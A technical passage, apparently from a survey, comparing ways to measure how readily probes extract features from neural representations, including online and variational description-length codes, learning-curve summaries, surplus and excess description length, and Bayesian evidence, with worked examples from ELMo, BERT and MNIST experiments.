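The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the expected number needed to encode the labels when the weights $\theta$ are drawn from $\beta$. For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding the weight as a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Leaving the weight at the prior takes no bits. Training adjusts $\beta$ to minimise the sum of the two terms, so the probe becomes more complex only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

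Voita and Titov use a sparsity prior from Louizos, Ullrich and Welling's work on compressing networks. The prior favours probes that leave most neurons unused, so training removes neurons that don't improve the fit enough to justify keeping them. The final architecture is therefore a second indication, alongside description length, of how hard the feature was to read. To predict parts of speech from ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and finished with 55 and 35. When trained to predict random tags, it finished with 272 and 260.

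The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times. The variational code needs a different loss function and a probe with distributions in place of weights. Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 epochs to give the pruning time to work.

### Experiments with ELMo

The code lengths below come from Voita and Titov's repeat of Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the probe learned from about 950,000 labelled words. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the random ones.

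| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is more than 60% longer. The probe can memorise random tags, but only with many examples or many weights. Layers 1 and 2 have almost equal accuracy on real tags, but the online code is 20% longer for layer 2.

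Voita and Titov then tried ten probe sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight settings and for the real tags in two, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. Changing the random seed could also change how the layers ranked by accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths barely changed across five seeds.

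Code length was less stable across probes for random tags than for real ones. Across the ten probe sizes, the online code for real tags on layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, but the code for random tags ranged from 477 to 790. The ranking stayed the same because the gap between the two was so wide. Code length apparently depends more on the probe when labels are hard to read, so the ranking of two fairly hard features might well change with the probe.

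The two codes also agree better on large differences than on small ones. On seven linguistic tasks, with ELMo's two contextual layers, they differ by about 15% at most. But the variational code is shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 on all seven tasks, while the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on two of them, entity labelling and relation classification. Accuracy is also higher for layer 2 on those two. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the codes give opposite results on whether training helped layer 2. The variational code is 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for an untrained one, but the online code is 55 for the trained network and 65 for the untrained one.

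For the untrained network in this comparison, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. On parts of speech, layer 1's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the similarity in accuracy between trained and untrained networks to the test sets, which makes this a less clear case for measuring description length. In the 17 datasets they examined, many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can memorise the answers with almost any vectors. When they removed such items from a part-of-speech test set, a linear probe still scored 83.3% on BERT, a relative drop of 14%, but only 24.8% on an untrained BERT, a relative drop of 62%.

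They conclude that description length is not strictly necessary for telling trained and untrained networks apart on these datasets. This is convincing for many of the tasks but not all. After the same filtering, trained and untrained BERT still score within two points of each other (64.5% and 63.1%) at detecting whether two words in newspaper text are grammatically linked. The online code has the problem too, since later blocks of the training data repeat words from earlier ones, and a probe that memorised those words gets a shorter code.

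Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that code length cannot add much for simple probes. With enough data, describing a model with $p$ parameters takes approximately $\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and this doesn't depend on the representation. But the datasets seem too small for this approximation. A linear probe from ELMo's 1,024 activations to 45 tags has about 46,000 parameters, so the formula gives about 458 kilobits for the model alone. In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe of similar size, with one hidden layer of 50 units, had a total online code length of 90 kilobits for the real tags.

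### Loose variational codes

Blier and Ollivier had found much less agreement between the codes. They trained image classifiers from scratch on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and reported the shortest code each method achieved.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code is more than five times as long as the online code on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises this length. The variational code also favoured small networks with poor test accuracy.

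In theory, the variational code exceeds an ideal Bayesian code (whose length is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence) by $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\text{posterior})$, the divergence of $\beta$ from the true posterior over the weights. The gap between the variational and online codes could have several causes. The optimisation may have stopped short of the best $\beta$. Blier and Ollivier's $\beta$ also treated the weights as independent normal variables, although a network's weights depend on each other in complicated ways. The ideal Bayesian code may itself be longer than the online one. Blier and Ollivier doubted that the prior was the main problem, because normal priors of different widths gave similar results.

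He and Lin (2020), however, found in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* that when they encoded MNIST images with a generative network, their approximate Bayesian code was short only if the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1. Dropping the prior's penalty gave the shortest code. Encoding images is a different problem from encoding labels, but the result is a good reason to try several priors before trusting a variational ranking.

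Neither of Voita and Titov's two codes is consistently shorter. For part-of-speech tags on ELMo's first contextual layer, the variational code is shorter than the online code in the control-task experiment (85 against 96 kilobits) but longer in the comparison with untrained networks (209 against 192). Voita and Titov suspect that the two codes agreed less well in Blier and Ollivier's experiments because of the variational method used there. Voita and Titov's probes also had a simpler task than an image classifier, since most of the processing of the input was already done. A feature that requires a more complicated probe probably has a posterior that is harder to approximate, which would make its variational code looser than a simpler feature's. The variational code would then exaggerate the difference between a simple cue and a structural property.

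### Codes longer than the uniform code

A code that uses a probe can be longer than one that ignores the representations, even if the probe is often right. The reason is that confident errors are very expensive (6.6 bits when the true label had a probability of 0.01). Suppose that a probe always gives 0.99 to its preferred answer and is right 80% of the time. It then costs

$$0.8 \times 0.0145 + 0.2 \times 6.64 = 1.34$$

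bits per label, against 1 bit for the uniform code. With this level of confidence, the probe has to be right about 85% of the time just to break even.

This is most likely to happen in the first few blocks, where a large probe can fit a handful of examples perfectly and become overconfident. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment on CIFAR-10, their best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 examples to make up for the bits it had lost by then. They call this the *catch-up phenomenon*, following earlier statistical work, and reduce it by letting the code switch between models, or between copies of one model that stopped training at different times.

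Voita and Titov's block schedule also makes the early blocks very small when the dataset is small. Their relation-classification data has 6,851 examples and 19 classes, so the first probe trains on about seven examples, too few to cover every class. For ELMo's layer 0, the online code on this task is 15.9 kilobits and the variational code is 11.5, by far the largest gap between the two codes on the trained network. Overconfident probes trained on the first blocks may explain part of this gap.

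A common remedy is to calibrate the probe by multiplying its scores by one adjustable number before the softmax, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) adopts this because large networks can overfit severely early in the sequence. The number can come from a small part of the data already sent, so the receiver can compute it too.

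Early blocks can be informative as well as wasteful. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks given only the red channel were no more accurate than networks given all three, but their code was about 430 bits shorter. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the networks given all three channels were still learning to ignore green and blue.

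### Blocks, order and training settings

The online code may not be the shortest way to send the labels, so its length is only an upper bound on the complexity of the data and the model together, as *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out. How close the bound is to the true value depends on several choices.

Block size affects the code length and can change which feature ranks as easier to read. The exact version of the code retrains the probe after every label. Larger blocks save computation but lengthen the code, because the probe used for the end of a block has not been trained on the labels at its start. In the running example, ending the blocks at 64, 256 and 1,024 labels, instead of doubling the endpoint each time, raises A's total from 215 to 256 bits and B's from 355 to 554. B's total rises more because its loss falls later. A very large first block can reverse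 the ranking. If the uniform code covers the first 512 labels and one probe encodes the rest, A takes 573 bits and B takes 538, so B ranks as easier to read even though the representations, probe and 1,024 labels are the same.

The order of the data affects the code length because the probe learns only from examples that have already arrived. In an extreme case, He and Lin sent MNIST one digit at a time to study forgetting, so their models had to encode each class before seeing any examples of it. For ranking features, the obvious precaution is to shuffle the data and average the code length over several orders, which also reduces the influence of the few examples in the first blocks.

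Regularization and other training settings can matter even more. With one network on CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues shortened the online code by 28%, from 32,400 to 23,300 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), without changing the data. They added calibration, smoothed the training labels and standardized the weights. The network was a full image classifier, and a small probe would probably gain less. Still, the information such a code measures depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. A difference of a few percent in code length between two features may reflect how well the settings suited each of them.

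Bornschein and colleagues also replaced retraining from scratch with their *replay* method, in which a single network keeps learning as the labels arrive. The network encodes each new batch before training on it, then revisits older examples. It picks these using several pointers that move through the old data in order and occasionally jump back to the start. Replay gave shorter codes than block-wise retraining at most computing budgets. Retraining from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 when the budget was large, perhaps because networks that have already trained on part of the data tend to generalize less well than new ones.

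Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied replay to probes. They fed pure sine waves to Chronos-Bolt, a frozen model for forecasting time series, and trained the probes to tell high frequencies from low ones. The fraction of bits saved relative to the uniform code was close to 1 in all four internal decoder blocks and lower at the output layer, especially for tasks at low frequencies. With random labels, the saving was zero or negative because trying to fit noise lengthened the code.

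The settings for these probes came from a search over 100 trials for the shortest code, so a poor learning rate is less of a concern. But a probe that learns by replay gets a limited number of updates per example and may not have finished learning from the labels it already has. Its code length therefore depends on both how much data the feature requires and how quickly the probe is optimised, so it isn't directly comparable with the code length from probes trained to convergence on every block.

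### Splitting the total into a model and the data

Blier and Ollivier suggest a simple way to separate the part of an online code that describes the probe from the part that describes the labels the probe gets wrong. The *data part* is the loss on all the labels of a probe trained on all of them, which is how long the message would be if the receiver already had that probe. The *model part* is the rest of the online code, the extra bits needed because the receiver has to learn the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the model part the regret, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

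For the running example, we can approximate the data part by multiplying the final held-out loss by 1,024. Feature A then has a data part of 123 bits and a model part of 92, and feature B has 20 and 335. These values fit the shapes of the two features' loss-data curves. Voita and Titov's results were also sensible, with a model part several times larger for random tags than for real ones under both codes.

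The split worked less well in Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, which studied RoBERTa models (close relatives of BERT) pre-trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. On most of the ten linguistic tasks, the total online code fell quickly up to about 100 million words of pre-training and little after that. The data part also fell steadily. The model part was generally smallest for the untrained networks, and with more pre-training it shrank on many tasks but not all. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from the model part about how accessible the features were.

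The low values for untrained networks show why the model part is a poor measure of extractability by itself. A probe that learns nothing from 1,024 balanced labels has a data part of 1,024 bits and a model part of zero, so the model part alone would rank an unreadable feature as the easiest. The size of the model part also depends on the coding scheme. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the online estimate is typically several times larger than the estimate from *requential* coding, a scheme in which a changing teacher model guides a student model's training. Overestimating every feature's model part by the same factor would not change the rankings, but the factor could easily differ between a feature that a probe learns in 64 examples and one that takes 500.

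## Learning curves, learning speed and the amount of data

A third way to measure extractability is to see how quickly a probe learns the feature. A probe can be quick because it needs few examples or because it needs few weight updates, and a probe that is quick in one sense may not be in the other. The loss-data curve shows the first by plotting loss against the number of examples, with a new probe fully trained for each number. A plot of loss against training steps in a single run shows the second.

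### Examples and steps

Suppose that two uncorrelated activations with mean zero each carry one feature, and that a linear probe learns by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. If an activation has mean square $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the error in its weight after $t$ steps is

$$e_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, e_0 .$$

An activation ten times as large has a $\lambda$ 100 times as large, so the probe learns its feature in roughly a hundredth of the steps. The amount of data needed can be the same, because with enough steps the probe can put a larger weight on the small activation.

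Standardizing the activations before probing removes this difference, and Whitney and colleagues did so in their experiments on handwritten digits. This makes sense for comparing representations whose scales are arbitrary, but less sense for predicting whether a network will rely on a feature, because fine-tuning starts from the activations at their actual sizes and the network may well learn to use the feature with the larger activation first.

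Whitney and colleagues also gave the probe the same number of updates at every dataset size, so a probe with 60 examples saw each one about 530 times as often as a probe with 31,936. The differences along their curve therefore come from the amount of data, not from shorter training. Stopping earlier on the small datasets made no difference.

The two axes coincide if a network goes through the data only once. After $t$ steps with batches of $b$ examples, it has seen $tb$ examples. Its loss at that point is usually higher than that of a probe trained to convergence on the same examples, so even here the curves differ in height. (Running losses of this kind have an exact link to Bayesian evidence, which comes up with that measure below.)

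Researchers often reduce either curve to one number, the *area under the learning curve*, but the number means little unless they name the axis. The online code length is an area of this kind. With blocks that end at $t_1 < \dots < t_S$, its expected value is

$$t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} (t_{i+1}-t_i)\,L(t_i).$$

Each term of the sum is the area of a rectangle under the loss-data curve. Its width is the number of labels in the block, and its height is the loss of the probe trained on all earlier blocks. When the blocks double in size, the loss at 512 examples counts eight times as much as the loss at 64.

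### Learning curves of language models

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, used the area under the learning curve to compare BERT with ELMo. They argued that final scores don't measure how fast a model adapts to a new task. A model that reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and never improves further may be a better learner than one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%.

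Yogatama and colleagues trained both models on MNLI and on SQuAD, a set of almost 90,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned BERT-base in the usual way and added a sizeable recurrent network to ELMo, rather than training small probes on frozen representations. Both models needed about 40,000 examples to come close to their final performance on either task, which the researchers considered surprisingly many for pre-trained models.

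They then trained the models on other question-answering and language tasks before training them on SQuAD. The F1 score here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT, after related tasks | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo, after related tasks | 82.3 | 54.5 |

The additional training barely changed the final scores but shortened BERT's code by more than two thirds. It also changed the ranking, since ELMo with this training has a code about half as long as plain BERT's, although its F1 score is four points lower. Much of the saving comes from the first block of 10,000 questions. A model with no experience of question answering must encode these answers with the uniform code, while the models with additional training could already answer many of them (BERT had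 an F1 score of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples). With smaller blocks, plain BERT would have stopped using the uniform code much sooner.

The absolute code lengths are hard to take literally. For MNLI, Yogatama and colleagues report 89 kilobits for BERT and 132 for ELMo, with blocks of 40,000 pairs. Encoding the first block of three-way labels with a uniform code takes 63 kilobits. In the remaining pairs, about 350,000, every wrong answer adds at least one bit, because the correct label had a probability of at most a half. If BERT gets 16% of them wrong, the total is at least 119 kilobits, more than the 89 reported. The unit or the set of labels must therefore differ from what the paper describes, so the comparison between models is more useful than the absolute values.

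In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) drew learning curves for much smaller amounts of data. They tested five models on eight reasoning tasks, mostly with 62 to 4,000 training examples. In the main setup, they froze the representations and used the language model's own output layer as the probe. If the task is to fill a gap in a sentence, this layer can produce answers before any training on the task. One task was to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a comparison of two people's ages. The training examples used ages from 43 to 120, and the test used ages from 15 to 38.

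"oLMpics" summarised each learning curve by its highest accuracy and by an average that gives more weight to small training sets. On the age task, RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT that masks whole words both reached 100%, so the highest accuracy showed no difference between them. Their weighted averages were 98 and 82, because RoBERTa was already right 98% of the time before any training on the task and BERT only 70%.

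Even a steep curve may reflect the probe more than the representation, so Talmor and colleagues added control curves. They removed nearly all the words from the age task, leaving the two numbers, and used nonsense words as answers. RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged along the curve, fell by 51 points to roughly chance. BERT's fell by only 15, which suggests that its probe partly learned to compare numbers from the training examples. In another task, the models had to predict how often something is true, such as how often chickens have horns. RoBERTa reached a weighted average of 44 and a maximum of 55, about the same as a baseline with context-free word vectors (46 and 56).

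BERT's results on the hardest comparison task are more ambiguous. The model had to say which of three people was the oldest, so chance was 33%. The whole-word version of BERT reached 65% with close to 4,000 examples, but its weighted average was only 41. Talmor and colleagues concluded that it learned the task during probing. They may be right, but the context-free baseline never got above 48%, so something in BERT's representations apparently made the task easier to learn. This advantage appeared only with larger training sets, so a summary that favours small ones hides it.

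### How the weighting changes the ranking

Talmor and colleagues describe their weighted average as related to the online code, but their average gives the most weight to the smallest training sets, whereas the code gives the most weight to the largest blocks. This difference matters in the running example because feature A (the surface cue) is easier to learn at first, while feature B (the structural property) has the lower final loss.

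| Summary of the loss-data curve | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average loss at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 examples | 0.198 | 0.444 |
| The same with 2,048 and 4,096 added | 0.176 | 0.323 |
| Average at the first five sizes with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.241 | 0.618 |
| Online code for 1,024 labels, bits | 215 | 355 |
| Online code for 2,048 labels, bits | 338 | 376 |
| Online code for 4,096 labels, bits | 584 | 417 |

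All three averages rank A above B, and A also has the shorter code up to about 2,430 labels. Beyond that, B's code is shorter, because each further label adds 0.12 bits to A's code and only 0.02 to B's. The plain average would also rank B above A, but only after the number of examples doubled 13 more times from 1,024, to more than 8 million.

The plain average is also an area under the learning curve, but with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Each doubling of the data counts equally, so the step from 64 to 128 examples has the same weight as the step from 2,048 to 4,096. On the linear axis that the code uses, the last doubling covers half of all the labels. Both axes are valid, but comparing two features by "area under the learning curve" requires choosing one. In this example, the choice determines which feature ranks higher for any dataset with between about 2,430 and 8 million labels.

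### Fixing the loss instead of the dataset size

Whitney and colleagues see a broader problem than the choice of weights. Probe accuracy and online code length both depend on the size of the dataset. If we substitute loss for accuracy, probe accuracy is a single point on the loss-data curve, and code length is the area under the curve up to that point. Mutual information is the height of the curve with unlimited data. None of these measures includes a standard for success, so each can be used to rank representations even when no probe has yet learned the task.

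Their theoretical example has two representations of a string of $d$ random bits. The label records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong with probability $\alpha$. The other is the raw string. A probe on the noisy label reaches the best possible accuracy, $1-\alpha$, almost at once. A learner given the raw string can get every label right by solving a system of linear equations, but only after seeing $d$ linearly independent strings. Accuracy and code length therefore rank the noisy label higher when the dataset is much smaller than $d$, and the raw string higher when it is much larger. An ordinary neural probe would probably do far worse on the raw string, because gradient descent has great difficulty learning odd-or-even rules. The curves of real features can still cross in the same way.

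They propose choosing a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ first and then measuring what it takes to reach it. The *$\varepsilon$ sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\,n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The *surplus description length* adds up the loss above the tolerance over an endless stream of examples:

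$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

It is the number of extra bits a sender uses because the probe has to learn, compared with a sender who starts with a trained probe of loss $\varepsilon$. The sum stops growing with more data once the curve has fallen to $\varepsilon$ and stays there, but it grows without limit if the curve never reaches $\varepsilon$.

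For feature A and a tolerated loss of 0.2, the loss exceeds the tolerated level by 0.8 bits for each of the first 64 labels and by 0.2 bits for each of the next 64, which gives 51.2 + 12.8 = 64 bits. The same calculation gives the other values.

| Tolerated loss, bits per label | Examples needed, A | Examples needed, B | Surplus bits, A | Surplus bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 128 | 512 | 64 | 227 |
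| 0.1 | never reached | 512 | unlimited | 278 |

The dataset size no longer affects the ranking, but the threshold now does. A is easier at a threshold of 0.2, and B is easier at 0.1 because A's loss never falls below 0.12. These thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 96.9% and 98.7%, using the same conversion as before. Few researchers would have a strong reason to prefer one to the other.

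For shared benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its held-out loss as the threshold. The threshold is then attainable from any representation at least as good as the raw data. For practical applications, they suggest taking the threshold from the system's specification, such as 80% accuracy per frame for an object detector. Sample complexity can be computed directly from accuracy in this case, because it requires only a score that improves with more data.

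Neither suggestion is easy to apply when forecasting reliance. The threshold should be the loss at which a feature can be read from the pre-trained network's representations well enough for fine-tuning to use it, and there is no obvious way to know this loss in advance. A researcher could instead report the ranking at many thresholds. This would show how the ranking depends on the threshold, but it amounts to plotting the loss-data curve with its axes swapped.

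### Experiments with a tolerated loss

Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST with three representations of the digits: the last hidden layer of a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the eight-number summary from an autoencoder trained on MNIST. They averaged each point on the curve over eight random samples and initialisations.

| Representation | Examples available | Held-out loss | Online code length | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
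|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 60 | 0.88 | 123 | more than 60 |
| Pixels | 60 | 1.54 | 147 | more than 60 |
| Autoencoder | 60 | 0.70 | 94 | more than 60 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 31,936 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Pixels | 31,936 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 31,936 | 0.13 | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder looks best by both loss and code length with 60 examples, but with 31,936 it has the highest loss and the CIFAR-10 network is best by every measure. With 60 examples, sample complexity gives only a lower bound for all three representations, so it does not wrongly rank the autoencoder first.

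Lower bounds can be misleading, though. With the larger dataset, the surplus description length is 1,837 for the pixels and at least 1,705 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's number is smaller only because its sum is unfinished. The same happens with feature A at a tolerated loss of 0.1. After 1,024 labels, its surplus is 113 bits, which looks much better than B's 278, but it exceeds B's after about 9,300 labels.

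The second experiment used part-of-speech tags and the three layers of ELMo. With 461 examples, layer 0, which doesn't use context, had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 examples, it had by far the longest. Layer 1 reached a loss of 0.1 after 237,967 examples and layer 2 after 474,838, while layer 0 never reached it. But the final losses of layers 1 and 2 were 0.08 and 0.09, so layer 2 might not have reached a slightly stricter threshold. The raw pixels were just as close to the threshold on MNIST, so in both experiments the numbers depend heavily on the choice of 0.1.

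The sample complexities are also fairly coarse, because each is the smallest dataset size tested at which the loss was low enough. On MNIST, each of the 20 sizes was about 57% larger than the one before, so a reported value of 3,395 means that the actual value is somewhere between about 2,170 and 3,395. Testing more sizes within that range would narrow it, as Whitney and colleagues did once for ELMo.

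Surplus description length comes with a guarantee, but a weak one. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and never rise as data are added, and the sample complexity is below $M$, the estimate from $K$ independent datasets is within

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $M = 512$, eight datasets and 95% confidence, this is 403 bits, which is more than B's entire surplus. The theorem assumes one test example per dataset, whereas the MNIST experiment used the whole test set, so the real error is presumably much smaller.

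### How much data a comparison needs

Noise can also produce a wrong ranking, because two probes may differ by chance. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) proposes a procedure for choosing the dataset size before collecting the data:

1. Run both probing configurations on a small pilot dataset and take the difference between their scores.
2. If the difference is very small, suspect that the comparison won't give a clear answer.
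3. Otherwise, put half of the difference into a generalization bound and solve for the number of training examples.
4. Add the validation and test data. If the three sets have relative sizes $\eta:1:1$, the total is $1+2/\eta$ times the training size, or 1.25 times for an 80/10/10 split.

In many such bounds, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so establishing a difference half as large takes four times as much data. In the running example, A leads by 21 points of accuracy with 128 examples, and B leads by 1.4 points with 1,024. Confirming the smaller gap would take roughly 225 times as much data as confirming the larger one.

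The procedure protects against chance differences but not against crossing curves. A pilot with 128 examples would show a large lead for A, which would lead to choosing a fairly small dataset, where A might still be ahead. If the curves may cross, running the pilot at two or more sizes can show whether the gap is shrinking.

### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires either a chosen threshold or the lowest loss that the model could possibly reach, which is usually unknown. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, from January 2026, replaces it with the loss that the trained model actually reaches. If $\theta_{i-1}$ are the model's weights just before it trains on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are its final weights, then

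$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The sum is the online code length from a single run, counting each example's loss only the first time the model sees it. Training may continue for more passes before the test. The paper interprets the difference as the information about the task that the model gained from the labels. A researcher can compute this difference from an ordinary training log and a test set.

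Excess description length resembles the model part of the code in Blier and Ollivier's split, except that it subtracts the loss on new examples instead of the loss on the training labels. Memorising the training set therefore doesn't lower the subtracted loss. The model parts given earlier, 92 bits for A and 335 for B, were calculated with the held-out loss, so they are also approximate excess description lengths.

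The paper's main results describe how the quantity behaves:

- It is never negative on average if no update is expected to make the model worse on new data. Training for too long can break this condition, and a negative value then means that the model has lost ability to generalise.
- With random labels it is zero on average, provided the model starts out well calibrated and doesn't become overconfident.
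- It is never larger than the surplus description length measured against the best achievable loss. The gap per example disappears as the data grow, provided the training method approaches that best loss.

This measure, like the code length of a probe trained by replay, reflects both how much data and how many training steps the network needs, without separating them. A learning rate ten times smaller makes the code longer even if both runs end at the same test loss. This may be an advantage for forecasting the outcome of fine-tuning, since the measurement can use the same network and optimiser as the fine-tuning.

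The paper aims to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. It predicts that the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits an ability, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches one. The running example follows this pattern if block-wise probes are used in place of a single run.

| Labels | Excess per label, A | Excess per label, B | Total excess, A | Total excess, B |
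|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 38 | 3 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 64 | 22 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 77 | 125 |
| 512 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 92 | 304 |
| 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 92 | 335 |

Feature A seems to need only eliciting, and B teaching, though this partly depends on where the measurement starts. With 32 labels, both features have a loss of 1 bit and an excess of zero, so A's excess per label also rises before it falls. The useful quantity seems to be the position of this peak.

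One of the paper's toy models makes this explicit. A task consists of $K$ equally common concepts, and the model can predict a concept once it has seen one example of it, which reduces the loss by $\Delta$. After $n$ examples, or $r=n/K$ examples per concept, the excess per example is approximately

$$\Delta\,\frac{1-e^{-r}-r\,e^{-r}}{r}.$$

It grows in proportion to $n$ at first, peaks at 0.298 $\Delta$ when $n$ is about 1.79 $K$, and then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A task with ten times as many concepts has the same curve but peaks at ten times as many examples. In the formula, elicitation and teaching differ only in the value of $K$.

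The paper also claims that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits of information about which rule holds. This can be true of an unlikely label. Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "present" for some input and all the others predict "absent". A "present" label then identifies the rule, and takes 10 bits to send. On average, though, a label can't provide many bits, because the information it gives about the rule is never more than the uncertainty about the label itself, which is at most one bit.

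So far, most of the experimental support comes from a preview of a companion study of Llama and Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The paper reports that the two patterns appeared across these models, and that first teaching a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100.

Excess description length has two drawbacks as a measure of extractability. It depends on the dataset size, which Whitney and colleagues wanted to avoid. Like the model part of a code, it is also low for a feature that the probe has barely learned. With 128 labels, B's total is 22 bits and A's is 64, so B would rank as easier to extract. Excess description length therefore has to be reported together with the final loss.

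### Matching the probing size to the fine-tuning run

Whitney and colleagues accept that accuracy at one dataset size can be the right measure when only a fixed amount of data will be available. Someone who plans to fine-tune on 10,000 examples is roughly in this position, so the obvious choice is to train the probes on 10,000 examples too. In the running example, B would then be easier to read, with a loss of 0.02 against 0.12.

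But a probe is trained on labels for the feature itself, whereas fine-tuning uses labels for the task. If the counterexample rate is 1%, only 100 of the 10,000 examples show that the spurious feature is unreliable. A probe trained on about 100 examples reads A far better than B. The gap is even larger in MNLI, where only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the word-overlap rule. Yogatama and colleagues' curves flatten after about 40,000 examples, so probing at MNLI's full size would probably compare features mainly by their final losses, while probing with 261 examples would compare how quickly they are learned.

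The effective amount of data is probably somewhere between the number of counterexamples and the size of the training set. The network also learns something about the target feature from the other 99% of the examples, though little once the spurious feature already predicts their labels. Probing at both sizes takes little compute. If the same feature ranks higher at both, the exact size matters little, but if the ranking changes in between, as it does for A and B, the forecast has to depend on the counterexample rate.

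The number of passes through the data also matters. A probe trained to convergence on 261 examples may process each of them hundreds of times, whereas fine-tuning often makes only a few passes. Limiting the probe to the same number of passes would make the comparison fairer, but its score would then depend on the learning rate and the scale of the activations.

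## Bayesian evidence and how the measures are related

Accuracy, code length and learning speed all describe probes after training. *Bayesian evidence*, or marginal likelihood, describes a probe family and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the probe's weights that a researcher fixes before looking at any labels. It is the probability that a probe with weights drawn at random from the prior would generate exactly the labels in the dataset. With $\alpha(\theta)$ for the prior, as in the variational code,

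$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int \alpha(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(y_j\mid\phi(x_j)\big)\,d\theta .$$

The product is the *likelihood*, which measures how well one setting of the weights fits the labels. The integral averages the likelihood over all settings. The result, the evidence, is usually tiny, so it is easier to work with its negative base-2 logarithm, in bits, where fewer bits mean higher evidence.

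### An exact case

A coin is simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose that a model ignores the representations and gives the label "present" the same unknown probability $q$ for every input, and that its prior is uniform, so that all values of $q$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The Bayesian evidence for eight "present" labels is

$$\int_0^1 q^8\,dq = \frac{1}{9},$$

or 3.2 bits, against 8 bits for the uniform code. If one label in a fixed place is "absent", the result is

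$$\int_0^1 q^7(1-q)\,dq = \frac{1}{72},$$

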